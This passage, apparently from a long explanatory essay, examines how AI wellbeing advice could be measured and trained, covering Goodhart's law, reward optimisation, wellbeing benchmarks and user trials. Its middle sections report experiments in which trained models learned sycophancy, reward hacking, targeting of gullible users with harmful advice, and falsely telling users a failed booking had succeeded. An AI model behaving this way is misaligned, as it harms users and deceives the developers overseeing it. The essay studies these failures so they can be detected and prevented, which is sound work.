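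Fabian and colleagues think policymakers should act on imperfect knowledge when the mechanism is well understood, when delay would do great harm, as with mental illness, or when the alternative is worse. They consider the mechanism behind gratitude training well understood and point to encouraging trials. That judgement seems too generous when applied to a model's general advice, because a taught programme that combines several exercises is very different from one line in a chat.

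### What a model should tell users

A model can say plainly that losing a job often hurts for a long time and that effective treatments exist for depression. If a user writes that she has been feeling flat, the model should ask how long this has lasted and whether she has lost interest in things she used to enjoy, since she may need treatment rather than a tip. If someone still feels low a year after redundancy, the model should tell them that this is common and avoid claiming that people get used to everything.

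A model can suggest thanking a friend, going for a walk, seeing people or trying a meditation course, as long as it says only that these are easy to try and might help some people a little. The standard of evidence should depend on how much harm the advice could do if it is wrong. A walk takes half an hour and is good for most people's health anyway, so weak evidence is enough. If a user is thinking of leaving her husband or taking a worse-paid job, a model shouldn't use an average from a happiness survey as a reason for her to do it.

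A model shouldn't tell people to aim for three positive emotions for each negative one, or claim that meaning improves gene expression or that money stops mattering at $75,000. It can explain the history of these claims to a user who asks.

Developers can test whether a model follows these rules. The failed claims still appear in popular books and in papers published long after the criticism, so a model's pre-training text will contain them many times. A useful test would ask whether the positivity ratio is true and also include a manager's request for a handout on workplace morale, because a model that answers the question correctly may still put the ratio in the handout. It would also check for the opposite mistake, in which a model is so skeptical of happiness research that it tells a depressed user nothing has been shown to work.

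## What happens to a wellbeing measure when it becomes a reward

Suppose a company surveys users' life satisfaction a month after their conversations with a model, and the answers pass every check a survey researcher would make. Training the model to raise those answers may still go badly because of Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) traces the law to the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that statistical patterns tend to collapse when people use them for control.

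### Random error and the size of the gain

Write a score S as wellbeing W plus an error e:

S = W + e

A developer who tries many versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest score will probably get a version that is better than average and also luckier than average. If wellbeing and error are unrelated and both follow bell curves, the size of the real gain depends on reliability:

expected gain in W = reliability × gain in S

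At a reliability of 0.7, an apparent gain of 1 point is on average a real gain of 0.7 points. This is the mildest form of Goodhart's law, and a developer can correct for it by multiplying the apparent gain by the reliability. If all the versions have equally reliable scores, the one with the highest score is still the best choice.

The reliability in this formula has to be for telling versions of the model apart. The figures of about 0.6 to 0.75 for a life satisfaction question are for telling people apart, and people's lives vary far more than an AI's replies could make them vary. Suppose the standard deviation of the versions' true effects is 5% of the standard deviation between users. With one user per version, the reliability is about 0.0025, so nearly all of an apparent gain is luck. To reach 0.7, the developer would need to average scores from about 930 users per version.

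*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same equation and finds only a weak effect when the error follows a bell curve. But if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, higher scores go with worse results among the top scores. Developers usually penalise a model for straying far from its starting behaviour, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that, if errors are extreme enough, a model can still earn a very high reward with almost no real improvement.

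A question with answers from 0 to 10 limits this danger, since no answer can be wrong by more than ten points. A reward model that predicts those answers can be wrong by more than that unless the developer limits its output.

### Errors that a model can influence

Random error doesn't depend on what the model says to the user. Consider an invented case in which it does. A model can reply to a troubled user in three ways:

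- A neutral reply changes nothing.
- Real help raises both her score and her wellbeing by 1.
- Pleasing her raises her score by 1.5 and lowers her wellbeing by 0.5.

Before training, the model gives neutral replies 60% of the time, real help 35% and pleasing replies 5%. Across these replies, the score and wellbeing correlate at 0.65, so a validation study would be reassuring.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard formula for what reward training does in the ideal case. The trained model gives each reply with a probability proportional to

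(starting probability) × e^(βr)

where r is the reward and β is how hard training pushes towards it. In the invented case, this gives:

| β | Real help | Pleasing | Average score | Average wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 35% | 5% | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 62% | 24% | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 48% | 51% | 1.24 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 11% | 89% | 1.44 | −0.33 |

At first, training improves users' lives because real help replaces neutral replies, but as training gets stronger, replies that only please users start to replace the help. At β = 4, users are worse off than they were with the untrained model, and at β = 8 they would be better off with only neutral replies. The score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady progress. An early trial that measured wellbeing properly would also show improvement, and the developer might take it as justification for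 training harder.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports this pattern in a small neural network trained with a checker that accepted some wrong answers. The share of answers the checker accepted kept rising, while the share that were correct eventually fell. The network gave fewer wrong answers that the checker accepted when the researchers audited more of them.

Shapira and colleagues prove that, in this ideal case, a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with e^(βr) among the starting model's replies, so it can spread without anyone deliberately rewarding it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation in which a trait spread even though it wasn't in the reward function, because it tended to accompany the quality that the function rewarded.

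Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement above correction. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others. Optimising harder for reward therefore isn't always harmful, and on most of these questions it made the replies more truthful.

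They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a model agrees with a false belief, just large enough to stop training from making such agreement more common. This requires a reliable detector of agreement, and they warn that training might exploit the detector's mistakes. A penalty for harmful comfort would be harder to build, because a developer can't look up whether it was good for a user to hear that her sister started the quarrel, as they could check a historical date.

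### How answers can rise when lives don't improve

Training makes replies more common if high wellbeing ratings tend to follow them, whatever the reason, so the effects below can occur without the model planning them.

The simplest way for a model to raise its wellbeing score is to lift the user's mood just before the survey. If the survey appears at the end of a chat, the model could learn to finish with a compliment. In the newer experiments, mood shifted answers by only about 0.15 standard deviations, but one model's advice may well affect a user's life even less, so training could reward the compliment more than the advice. Emailing the survey a day later would help, unless the model learned to send the user a cheerful message beforehand.

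Training a model to be warm can also make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), this training raised error rates by about 7.6 percentage points on the original questions and 11 points when the user also stated a belief.

A model could also raise satisfaction scores by lowering the user's standards. Someone who wants to finish a degree may become more satisfied if the AI persuades her that hardly anyone finishes. Giving up a goal is sometimes wise, but the developer can't tell from the survey whether it was wise in her case. Asking her to rate an invented person's life may reveal that her standards have fallen, but not whether she was right to lower them.

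The third way is to drive unhappy users away. Suppose 80 users would answer 7 and 20 would answer 3, so the average is 6.2. If the model is brisk with people in distress and half of the unhappy users leave, the average among those who remain rises to about 6.6, though nobody's life has improved. To avoid rewarding this, the developer has to survey everyone who started, including people who have deleted the app. Those people are the least likely to reply, so an average of only the replies would still contain part of the error.

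### Models that learned to manipulate feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) that a model could learn much worse habits than flattery. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it well if it supported them. In another, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure.

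The model learned to encourage the drug use and to say that the booking had succeeded. When only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful support, it learned to give harmful advice to those users and behave well with nearly everyone else. It identified them from descriptions of traits such as gullibility or dependence on the chatbot.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying and began talking users out of their trips. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change. When asked to write out its reasoning, the therapy model almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. Developers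 therefore can't take a model's stated concern for users as evidence that training has worked.

The researchers built the flaw into the feedback and tested no real users, so the experiment doesn't show how often real users reward harmful advice. They also acknowledge that some of the settings are unrealistic. But the result for the 2% suggests that an average over all users could look fine while a few are seriously harmed.

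Since then, researchers have used something closer to a wellbeing score as the reward. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B in conversations with simulated users, each with a personality, a problem and a hidden intention. The simulated user updated an emotion score from 0 to 100 after every reply, and the reward was the final score divided by 100. The model's score on a test of emotional support rose from 13.3 to 79.2, and it largely kept its ability in mathematics and coding.

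Wang and colleagues hoped that varied simulated users and a score with visible reasons would prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. But by default, the same language model, DeepSeek-V3, played the users in both training and testing. The improvement therefore shows that the trained model got better at satisfying this simulator. It is weaker evidence that real people would feel better, and it doesn't show how their lives would be going a month later.

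Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in this kind of training in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*. About a quarter of Wang's simulated users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues varied this share from 0 to 50% and tested the resulting models on 1,000 posts from the Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues had used. The community had blamed the poster in half of these posts.

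The untrained model told 34% of the blamed posters that they weren't in the wrong. Training without validation-seeking users barely changed that figure, but each additional 10 percentage points of such users raised it by 3 to 4 points. The trained models could still tell blamed posters from blameless ones about as well as before, but they sided with both more often.

Asking for honesty did not measurably reduce the increase, which was 11 points when blamed posters asked to be told directly if they were wrong and 13 points when they did not. A user who wants the truth may therefore get a worse answer because other users wanted comfort.

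The model in Williams's experiment could identify the users who would reward harmful advice, and it targeted them. Zhang's model had no way to identify who wanted validation, so it lowered its standard for everyone. When Zhang and colleagues revealed the users' goals during training, their model began targeting users too, siding with at least 96% of the posters who asked for validation, whether or not they were at fault, and becoming harsher toward most of the other posters who had been blamed. Personal information may protect some users from flattery intended for others, but it doesn't make the model judge anyone's situation better.

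Other models trained for empathy show a similar pattern. Five of the six publicly released models the researchers could use were more likely than their original versions to side with blamed posters who asked for honesty. Each model also differed from its original in training data and methods, so these comparisons don't isolate the cause. The main experiment does, but it used simulated users and mostly one small model. Zhang and colleagues suggest checking the mix of users before training and adding some who reward being challenged. They also tried penalizing models for siding with users, but the results were inconsistent when they repeated the training.

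Standard tests again missed the change. One counted a warm reply as validating even when the reply told the poster they were at fault, so it measured warmth rather than whether the model had excused bad behaviour. To detect the change, a developer would have to test the model separately on people who were at fault and people who weren't, and include people who ask for the truth.

### How many users a small effect takes

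A developer could avoid simulators and wait for real users' answers, but real effects on wellbeing are hard to see. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two equal groups, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about this many people in each group:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Detecting a difference of 0.10 standard deviations takes about 1,570 people per group, and detecting 0.05 takes about 6,300. On a scale from 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of 2, these differences are 0.2 and 0.1 points. An AI's advice could plausibly have effects this small, since even whole programmes of gratitude exercises have modest effects.

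A large company can easily find 12,600 users for one comparison, and it can reduce that number by asking everyone the same question beforehand. If the earlier and later answers correlate at 0.59, as they did over two weeks in Krueger and Schkade's study, about 4,100 people per group are enough to detect a difference of 0.05. But if only 30% of users reply to the follow-up, the company has to enrol almost 14,000 per group. Mitchell and colleagues note that trials of AI use lose participants and typically last only weeks, so slower effects may not appear.

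Training involves many comparisons. If a company tests 100 changes that do nothing, two or three will probably look like significant improvements by chance. Training also usually compares individual replies. If one reply really is better than another by 0.05 standard deviations, and each goes to a different user, the user with the better reply will report higher wellbeing only about 51.4% of the time.

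A reward model can combine huge numbers of such weak comparisons, but it needs less data to pick up larger effects. If a closing compliment raises answers by 0.15 standard deviations, the company needs only about 700 people per group to detect it. Detecting an improvement of 0.05 would take nine times as many. With limited data, the model could learn to reward the compliment long before it learned to reward the better advice. More data would help it detect the benefit of the advice, but wouldn't show that the compliment was worthless.

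### Letting a model predict wellbeing

It would be much cheaper to have a language model predict how satisfied each user is. The scenario-rating model in the AI Safety Book gives a score of −6 to touching a coin to the exposed prongs of a plugged-in charger, which a voice assistant once suggested to a ten-year-old. Such a score could block dangerous advice, but a reward for ordinary conversations has to make much finer distinctions.

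*Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models predict people's own ratings of their life satisfaction. The researchers took 1,000 people from each of 64 countries in the World Values Survey and wrote a profile of each person that included age, income, health, religion and trust in government. They then asked four language models to predict each person's life satisfaction from 0 to 10 without seeing the real answer. For comparison, they fitted ordinary regressions to 80% of the survey and tested them on the remaining 20%.

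The language models were wrong by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average. The regressions had the advantage of learning from real answers, but they were still wrong by 1.37 points, because people in similar circumstances can feel very differently about their lives. The differences a developer hopes to detect are about a tenth of that error.

The models were least accurate for people who rated their lives at 4 or below, the group a developer should worry about most. They were also less accurate in poorer countries with less internet access. After the researchers accounted for personal circumstances, countries' average satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below that of the United States to 1.0 above it, but the models put most countries within half a point of the United States. They underestimated satisfaction in Mexico, Colombia and Peru, and overestimated it in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Nigeria and Kenya.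 Telling Claude that satisfaction tends to be lower in sub-Saharan Africa reduced its errors there, but also changed its predictions for Latin America.

The models also gave too much weight to education and too little to income and to how free people felt. A developer who used them as a reward might train an assistant to recommend another degree to someone who mainly needs to get away from a controlling boss.

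These errors may come partly from what people write about happiness. In another experiment, Pataranutaporn and colleagues gave the models fabricated research papers in which one imaginary experience, such as listening to unicorn voices, raised life satisfaction and another, such as having a dinosaur companion, lowered it. Three of the four models then predicted intermediate life satisfaction for phrases with meanings between the two, which the papers had not mentioned. Reversing the papers' findings reversed the predictions. A predictor trained on many magazine articles about gratitude journals may likewise reward an assistant for recommending the journals, whether or not they work.

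*Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, September 2026) repeated the exercise with six newer models and 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories. The newer models reproduced much of the social pattern, predicting that satisfaction rises with income and varies more among poorer people, as it does in the survey. But their predictions varied too little. Within income groups, the spread was 24% smaller than in the survey for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 60% smaller for GPT-5.6 Luna.

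Part of this compression is unavoidable, and Powdthavee found that regressions also compress the spread. When a profile leaves out what matters most, such as a recent bereavement, the best guess is close to the average for people with similar profiles. Such guesses are sensible for predicting a population's average, but a reward based on them would miss many of the users who are doing badly. Powdthavee also found that the models often misjudged how common very low satisfaction was, and he doesn't regard their predictions as a reliable substitute for human answers.

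Both studies tested whether models could predict how satisfied people are, but a reward has to measure how much a reply changes someone's satisfaction. When Powdthavee moved people one step up a ten-step income scale in their profiles and changed nothing else, Claude Sonnet 5 raised its predictions by 0.15 points. Nobody knows whether a real pay rise would have made those people that much more satisfied. A chatbot under training can't raise a user's pay, but it can change what she writes. If it gets her to describe her job as "a chance to grow", the predictor may raise her score even though her job hasn't changed.

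A developer could train its own wellbeing predictor on its users' real answers, and that predictor would probably be more accurate. But it would be a reward model like any other, and the developer would know its accuracy only for the conversations it had learned from. As training changed the assistant's replies, the developer would have to keep asking users how they were, including those who had stopped using the assistant.

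## Whether expert rubrics can stand in for users' outcomes

Instead of surveying users, a developer can have experts decide in advance what a good reply looks like. Several groups have built wellbeing benchmarks this way, each with a fixed set of test questions or conversations and a rule for scoring a model's replies. Developers use benchmarks mainly to evaluate models, but the same kind of expert standard can shape training. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on its October 2025 update to ChatGPT, and reported 65 to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the behaviour it wanted.

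To build a benchmark, someone has to pick the dimensions of wellbeing, write the criteria, choose the conversations, grade the replies and combine the grades. Any of these choices can change which model scores highest.

### The Flourishing AI Benchmark

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh et al., July 2025) tested 28 models on 1,229 questions about character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Gloo, a technology company that serves churches and other faith groups, directed the research. The first six topics come from the work of Tyler VanderWeele, who runs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. The researchers added faith, citing studies by the Barna Group, which researches faith and culture. VanderWeele treats religious community as a pathway to flourishing, not one of its main components.

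About 70% of the questions have a right answer. Most of these come from existing exams, including multiple-choice questions on moral scenarios, medicine and world religions from MMLU, a widely used test of models' knowledge. The other questions ask for advice, and language models wrote most of them. A language model also wrote the happiness exam from a paper by VanderWeele on activities for flourishing. A model does well on that exam by agreeing with the paper, whether or not the activities work.

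Other models, including GPT-4o mini, graded the advice. Each acted as an expert, such as a financial professional, and answered 25 yes-or-no questions like "Is the response actionable?" The weighted answers add up to a total between −103 and 32.5. Hilliard and colleagues turn every negative total into 0 and rescale the rest to 0 to 100. Promoting harmful behaviour subtracts 100 points, which guarantees a 0, but a reply that only defers to someone else also gets a 0. So a model that only tells a diabetic to ask his doctor could score the same as one that tells him to stop his insulin. That may not matter much for ranking good advisers, but it would be dangerous if the score were used as a training reward.

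The judges also looked at replies to questions from other dimensions if they thought the replies relevant to their own. The faith judge, for instance, might grade advice about marriage. Each dimension's score is the geometric mean of the exam, the advice and these extra grades. OpenAI's o3 scored 74, 43 and 25 on the three parts of faith:

(74 × 43 × 25)^(1/3) = 43

The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimensions, so a strong dimension cannot fully make up for a weak one. The best model, o3, scored 72. It would have scored 73 with an ordinary average, and 78 if the faith dimension were left out. No model reached 90, the researchers' threshold for strong alignment with flourishing, which they call "somewhat arbitrary". They tested each model only once.

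Under this rule, improvements to the lowest grades count most. In replies to questions about other subjects, o3 got 25 for faith and 80 for finances. Raising the faith grade by 10 points would add about 1.2 points to its total, while raising the finances grade by 10 would add only 0.4. A developer who trained on the total might therefore get a model that brings up faith when people ask about money or marriage. Some believers would welcome that, but an atheist asking about his pension probably wouldn't.

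The results also suggest that the judges responded more to how advice sounded than to what the adviser knew. Llama 3.2 1B, a model small enough to run on a phone, got 23% on the health exam, about what guessing would get on four-option questions. The judges gave its health advice 88 and o3's 92, although o3 got 78% on the exam. Everyday advice takes less knowledge than a medical exam, but it would be surprising if the two models were almost equally good at it.

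The character exam has a different problem. GPT-4o mini scored 6% on the moral scenarios and several other models scored about 10%, while random guessing would average 25%. Scores this far below chance suggest a fault in how the test presented or marked the questions.

### ImpactBench

Other experts have chosen different dimensions. MIT Media Lab's *Towards Open Benchmarks for Human Flourishing with AI* describes an October 2025 workshop at which 80 experts from more than 40 institutions settled on three: reasoning and agency, curiosity and learning, and healthy emotional and social lives. Gloo's list includes money and faith, which MIT's omits, but has no separate dimension for learning. A model that teaches well and avoids religion would therefore rate higher by MIT's list than by Gloo's.

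A year later, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, introduced a much larger test, with 809 metrics drawn from 26 benchmarks. Each metric describes a behaviour a judge can look for in a conversation and labels it as beneficial or harmful. For example, helping a student reason towards her own solution counts as beneficial, and doing the task for her counts as harmful. That criterion makes sense for a student, but it would also penalise a model that simply translated someone's messages to their Brazilian mother-in-law.

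Researchers can submit new metrics with a justification, such as a peer-reviewed paper. This keeps out pure opinion, but peer review alone is a weak test. Fredrickson and Losada's positivity ratio would have passed it from 2005, when it was published, until 2013, when the mathematical model behind it was withdrawn.

The team ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models, an average of six per model for each metric, and had a language model judge them. The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the undesirable ones in 53.1%. They did worst on learning and skills, where they avoided the undesirable behaviours only 16.3% of the time. The gap between the best and worst models was 15.9 percentage points for showing desirable behaviours, which is fairly small, and 38.6 points for avoiding undesirable ones.

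Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found that the models' rankings changed with the benchmark, the user's age, and the weights given to harm and help. The rankings of the three invented policies for heavy users also changed with the weights. A developer who cares mostly about avoiding harm may therefore choose a different model from one who cares mostly about help. The researchers publish the scores behind each total, so a developer can at least see which scores led to a high rank.

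### MentalHealthBench

OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a test that more than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop. OpenAI says most earlier tests focused on emergencies and used broad, predefined criteria. Many people talk to ChatGPT about their mental health when they are not in an emergency and want help with everyday stress, a difficult relationship or a friend they are worried about.

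*OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), a brief Chinese news item from DoNews, reports that the benchmark has 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages. The simulated users include teenagers, adults and carers, in situations ranging from ordinary to urgent. The experts, who came from 22 countries, wrote 5,262 weighted criteria, about four per conversation.

Its predecessor, HealthBench, covers all of medicine and is more detailed, with almost ten criteria per conversation. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries helped to write it and that GPT-4.1 does the grading. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all reported HealthBench results for their models. But *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) found that only 610 of its 5,000 conversations were relevant to mental health, so a 10-point drop on those would lower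 a model's overall score by just over 1 point and be easy to miss without a separate mental health test.

MentalHealthBench is closer to clinical practice than the other two benchmarks because experts can tailor criteria to a particular conversation. It also avoids some of the dispute over what a good life is, since almost everyone agrees that panic attacks are bad for people. But an expert who writes a criterion for replies to someone deciding whether to leave her husband still has to say what a helpful reply would do, and will probably never learn how such a decision turned out.

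### Agreement between graders

When developers call a rubric "validated", they often mean that different graders give the same marks. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues report that their automated judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so they also report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

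The judge and the experts agreed in five out of six cases, with a kappa of 0.667. This implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in half the cases, so the judge got two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement. That is good enough to compare models that differ a lot. It is less reassuring when the judge's verdicts are used as a training reward, because training would favour any kind of reply that the judge wrongly passes. Judge models can also be consistently too lenient, overrating replies to counselling questions and missing risks that clinicians notice.

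Comparing a judge with the majority also hides how much the experts agree, since a three-to-two vote counts as much as a unanimous one. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) raises the possibility that mental health experts disagree because they hold different views of what a good reply is, rather than because some were careless. Suppose a man tells an AI that he can't face his brother's wedding. One therapist might want the AI to help him go, because staying away could make his fear worse. Another might want it to help him decline without guilt. A rubric that averages their views may reward a vague reply that neither therapist would give.

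Agreement between graders is the best established of the three kinds a developer might look for, though its level varies by benchmark. Even perfect agreement would show only that the graders apply the rubric the same way.

### Agreement between experts and users

Experts and users often like the same replies. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), both therapists and ordinary participants rated AI replies higher than therapists' replies for clarity, encouragement and respect. Neither group was good at telling which replies came from an AI. Yet 74% of participants said they would rather go to a human therapist if they needed support. A rubric based on what people praise in replies may therefore miss what they want from whoever supports them.

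In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) asked teachers, counsellors, fitness coaches and others with experience of giving advice to judge replies to 50 Reddit posts about self-discipline, without knowing who had written each reply. The raters ranked GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the top-voted Reddit comments, and the gap grew when they considered which advice would do most good in the long run. They rated GPT-5, the newer and generally more capable model, below GPT-4o on every measure except sycophancy, where it did slightly better.

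In a separate survey of 148 undergraduates, many said they would rather discuss a personal problem with a friend-like AI or an ordinary chatbot than with a coach. The raters had preferred structured advice like a coach's. The two groups answered different questions, so their answers don't directly conflict, but they suggest that users may not choose to confide in a model built to match an expert's preferences.

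Experts and users seem to agree on whether a reply is clear and respectful, but agree less on what sort of adviser people should have. When they disagree, the experts aren't automatically right, because a counsellor may know more than the user about depression but knows less about the user's marriage. Even when they agree, both may be wrong about what will help. Kumar and colleagues' raters predicted long-term benefit, but nobody followed the Reddit users to see whose advice worked.

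### Agreement between scores and later wellbeing

A rubric can stand in for users' outcomes only if it gives higher scores to replies that leave people better off. None of the three benchmarks can show this alone, because they use exam questions, written scenarios and simulated conversations. No real person received the replies, so there were no outcomes to compare with the scores.

The link between expert rubrics and users' outcomes is strongest for severe harm. In August 2026, Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, published an evaluation of how 77 versions of AI models respond to simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Transluce worked with more than 30 clinical experts to define 14 behaviours. The effect on people in crisis is well understood for half of these behaviours, such as those already established in suicide prevention. The other half were more exploratory,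 including helping with fiction that may be about the user's own suicide.

Even in a crisis, where clinical research is most advanced, experts know the effects of only half the behaviours on the list. That knowledge comes mostly from what people do for each other, and it may not apply to a chatbot, which can't visit someone after asking about suicidal thoughts, as a friend could.

Less is known about ordinary conversations. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a review of 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots, by Alexander Diel, John Torous, Pim Cuijpers and others. They catalogued 22 types of harm but concluded that nobody yet knows how often false statements, bias or sycophancy occur, or how they affect users. A rubric can still penalise flattery because honesty matters for its own sake, but the size of the penalty can't yet be based on how much harm the flattery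 does.

A stand-in can predict an outcome, yet improving the stand-in can make the outcome worse. After a heart attack, patients with certain irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors in the 1980s gave them drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. A large trial then found that patients on two of these drugs died more often than patients on a placebo. Similarly, good conversations may contain many open questions, but a model trained to ask more of them might only exhaust people.

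### Why rubrics are still useful

Rubrics produce results quickly. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations and could test the same simulated user with models released two years apart, which no study of real users can do. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2 to 36% of these conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. A difference that large is worth knowing about even if nobody knows exactly how many people the newer models protect. Simulation also avoids exposing real people in crisis to the worse models.

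People can also inspect a rubric, like any explicit measure. For example, anyone can see that Gloo's benchmark scores both deferral and harm as 0, or recalculate its results without the faith dimension.

Rubric scores are also harder to sway than users' survey answers. A compliment at the end of a chat may raise a survey answer, but it doesn't help a model meet the criterion "asks how long the low mood has lasted". Vague criteria offer less protection. If the criterion is that a reply is "supportive", a judge model may score warm language higher, much as a user would, and Llama's 88 for health advice suggests that some judges do.

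These strengths make a rubric a good way to check whether a model does what its designers intended, but not whether they intended the right thing. In the case of the retired man with the AI companion, anyone who writes a rubric that rewards encouraging human contact has already decided that his old friends matter more than his contented evenings. Users who disagree have no say in the scores, whereas a survey would at least count their answers.

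### A study that would link scores to outcomes

Comparing the wellbeing of users with high-scoring and low-scoring conversations would be the easiest study, but would give misleading results. People in distress have harder conversations, in which models make more mistakes, so low scores would be associated with low wellbeing even if the replies had no effect.

The developer should instead vary the AI's behaviour. Suppose a rubric rewards eight behaviours, such as asking how long a problem has lasted, suggesting a gratitude practice, or encouraging the user to ring a friend. For each user who agrees to take part, the developer could independently switch each behaviour on or off at random. Three months later, someone other than the AI would ask all the users about their lives without mentioning AI, and would also ask some of their friends how the users are doing.

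Each behaviour would be given to half the users, so the developer could test all eight on the same people. Detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 6,300 people in each half, or 12,600 in total. Eight separate trials of that size would need about 100,000. The single trial is large enough only if the effect of each behaviour doesn't depend on the others. If a probing question helps only when the model has first acknowledged the user's feelings, the developer would need more people to discover that.

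The results would give the rubric's weights some basis in users' outcomes. If suggesting a gratitude practice made no detectable difference to those outcomes, it would no longer count as "essential", no matter how many experts had voted for it.

Developers use the total score to choose between models, so it would also be worth testing whether that score predicts users' average wellbeing. The test would need many versions of a model with different scores, each with its own randomly assigned users. With ten versions, a true correlation of 0.5 would be hard to tell from none, because chance could easily put the measured correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.9. With forty versions, the range would narrow to roughly 0.2 to 0.7. Forty versions with about 930 users each would take some 37,000 people, which is a lot for a university but very few for a company with a billion users.

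As with a reward model, a good result would apply only to replies like the ones in the study. A model trained on the criterion about low mood might ask every user how long they have felt low, even when their question has nothing to do with mood, so the developer would have to repeat the study with the trained model.

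## What trials show about AI use and users' wellbeing

Several trials have followed people for weeks after they talked to an AI or gave one up. These trials are much smaller than the forty-version study that could check a rubric against users' lives, and most compare using an AI with doing something else, rather than one kind of reply with another. The effects are small, and whether they look good or bad depends heavily on what the comparison group was doing.

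### Personal advice compared with talk about hobbies

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the UK government's AI Security Institute with 2,302 people chosen to represent the UK population. Each person picked health, careers or relationships as a subject, then talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned people to nine groups. In eight of them, GPT-4o, following different instructions in each group, gave advice on the person's chosen subject. The ninth was a control group that talked to GPT-4o about hobbies or interests.

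About 95% of participants answered follow-up questions two to three weeks later. Of those who had received personal advice, 75.6% said they had followed it. In the control group, 59.5% also said they had followed advice, because GPT-4o gives tips even in a chat about hobbies. People were hardly more cautious when more was at stake, and over 60% followed advice that was time-consuming, hard to reverse or likely to have large consequences.

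The researchers combined ten questionnaires on matters such as mood, anxiety and depression into one wellbeing score. Straight after the conversation, people who had received advice scored 0.09 lower than controls who had chatted about hobbies, perhaps because problems are less pleasant to think about. At the follow-up they scored 0.02 lower, with a plausible range from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. So any benefit of the advice over a chat about hobbies was probably tiny.

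Everyone in Luettgau and colleagues' trial talked to an AI, so the trial can't show how talking to an AI affects wellbeing. Wellbeing rose briefly after both kinds of conversation, but participants were answering the same questionnaires for the second time, which can itself change answers. The researchers also replaced any reply that an automatic detector flagged as harmful. Without this filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. The results therefore apply to an ordinary member of the public having one filtered conversation, not to someone in distress using an unfiltered AI for months.

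Without the control group, a developer might have made the serious mistake of concluding that the personal advice worked and training the model to give more of it. By the follow-up, people who followed the advice had gained 0.11 more wellbeing than people who ignored it. They also rated it about one point higher on a five-point scale when asked whether it had made them feel better. But people in the control group who followed their tips about hobbies showed the same pattern, with a wellbeing gap of 0.17. Someone who is ready to change her life may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better later, whatever the advice was.

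Control groups can also prevent a false alarm. At the follow-up, roughly 6 to 8% of people in each group had clearly worse symptoms of depression or anxiety. That rate would have looked alarming among people who had taken advice from an AI if there had been no comparison group who had talked about gardening or football.

Researchers from MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial in 2025 in which, again, everyone used a chatbot. They randomly assigned 981 people to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Neither assignment had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the AI or problematic use. But the text group and the two voice groups had about 330 people each, so the trial could easily have missed effects much smaller than 0.2 standard deviations. People who chose to use the chatbot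 more did worse, whichever version they had. This could be because heavy use harms people or because people who are already struggling use chatbots more.

### AI compared with life as usual

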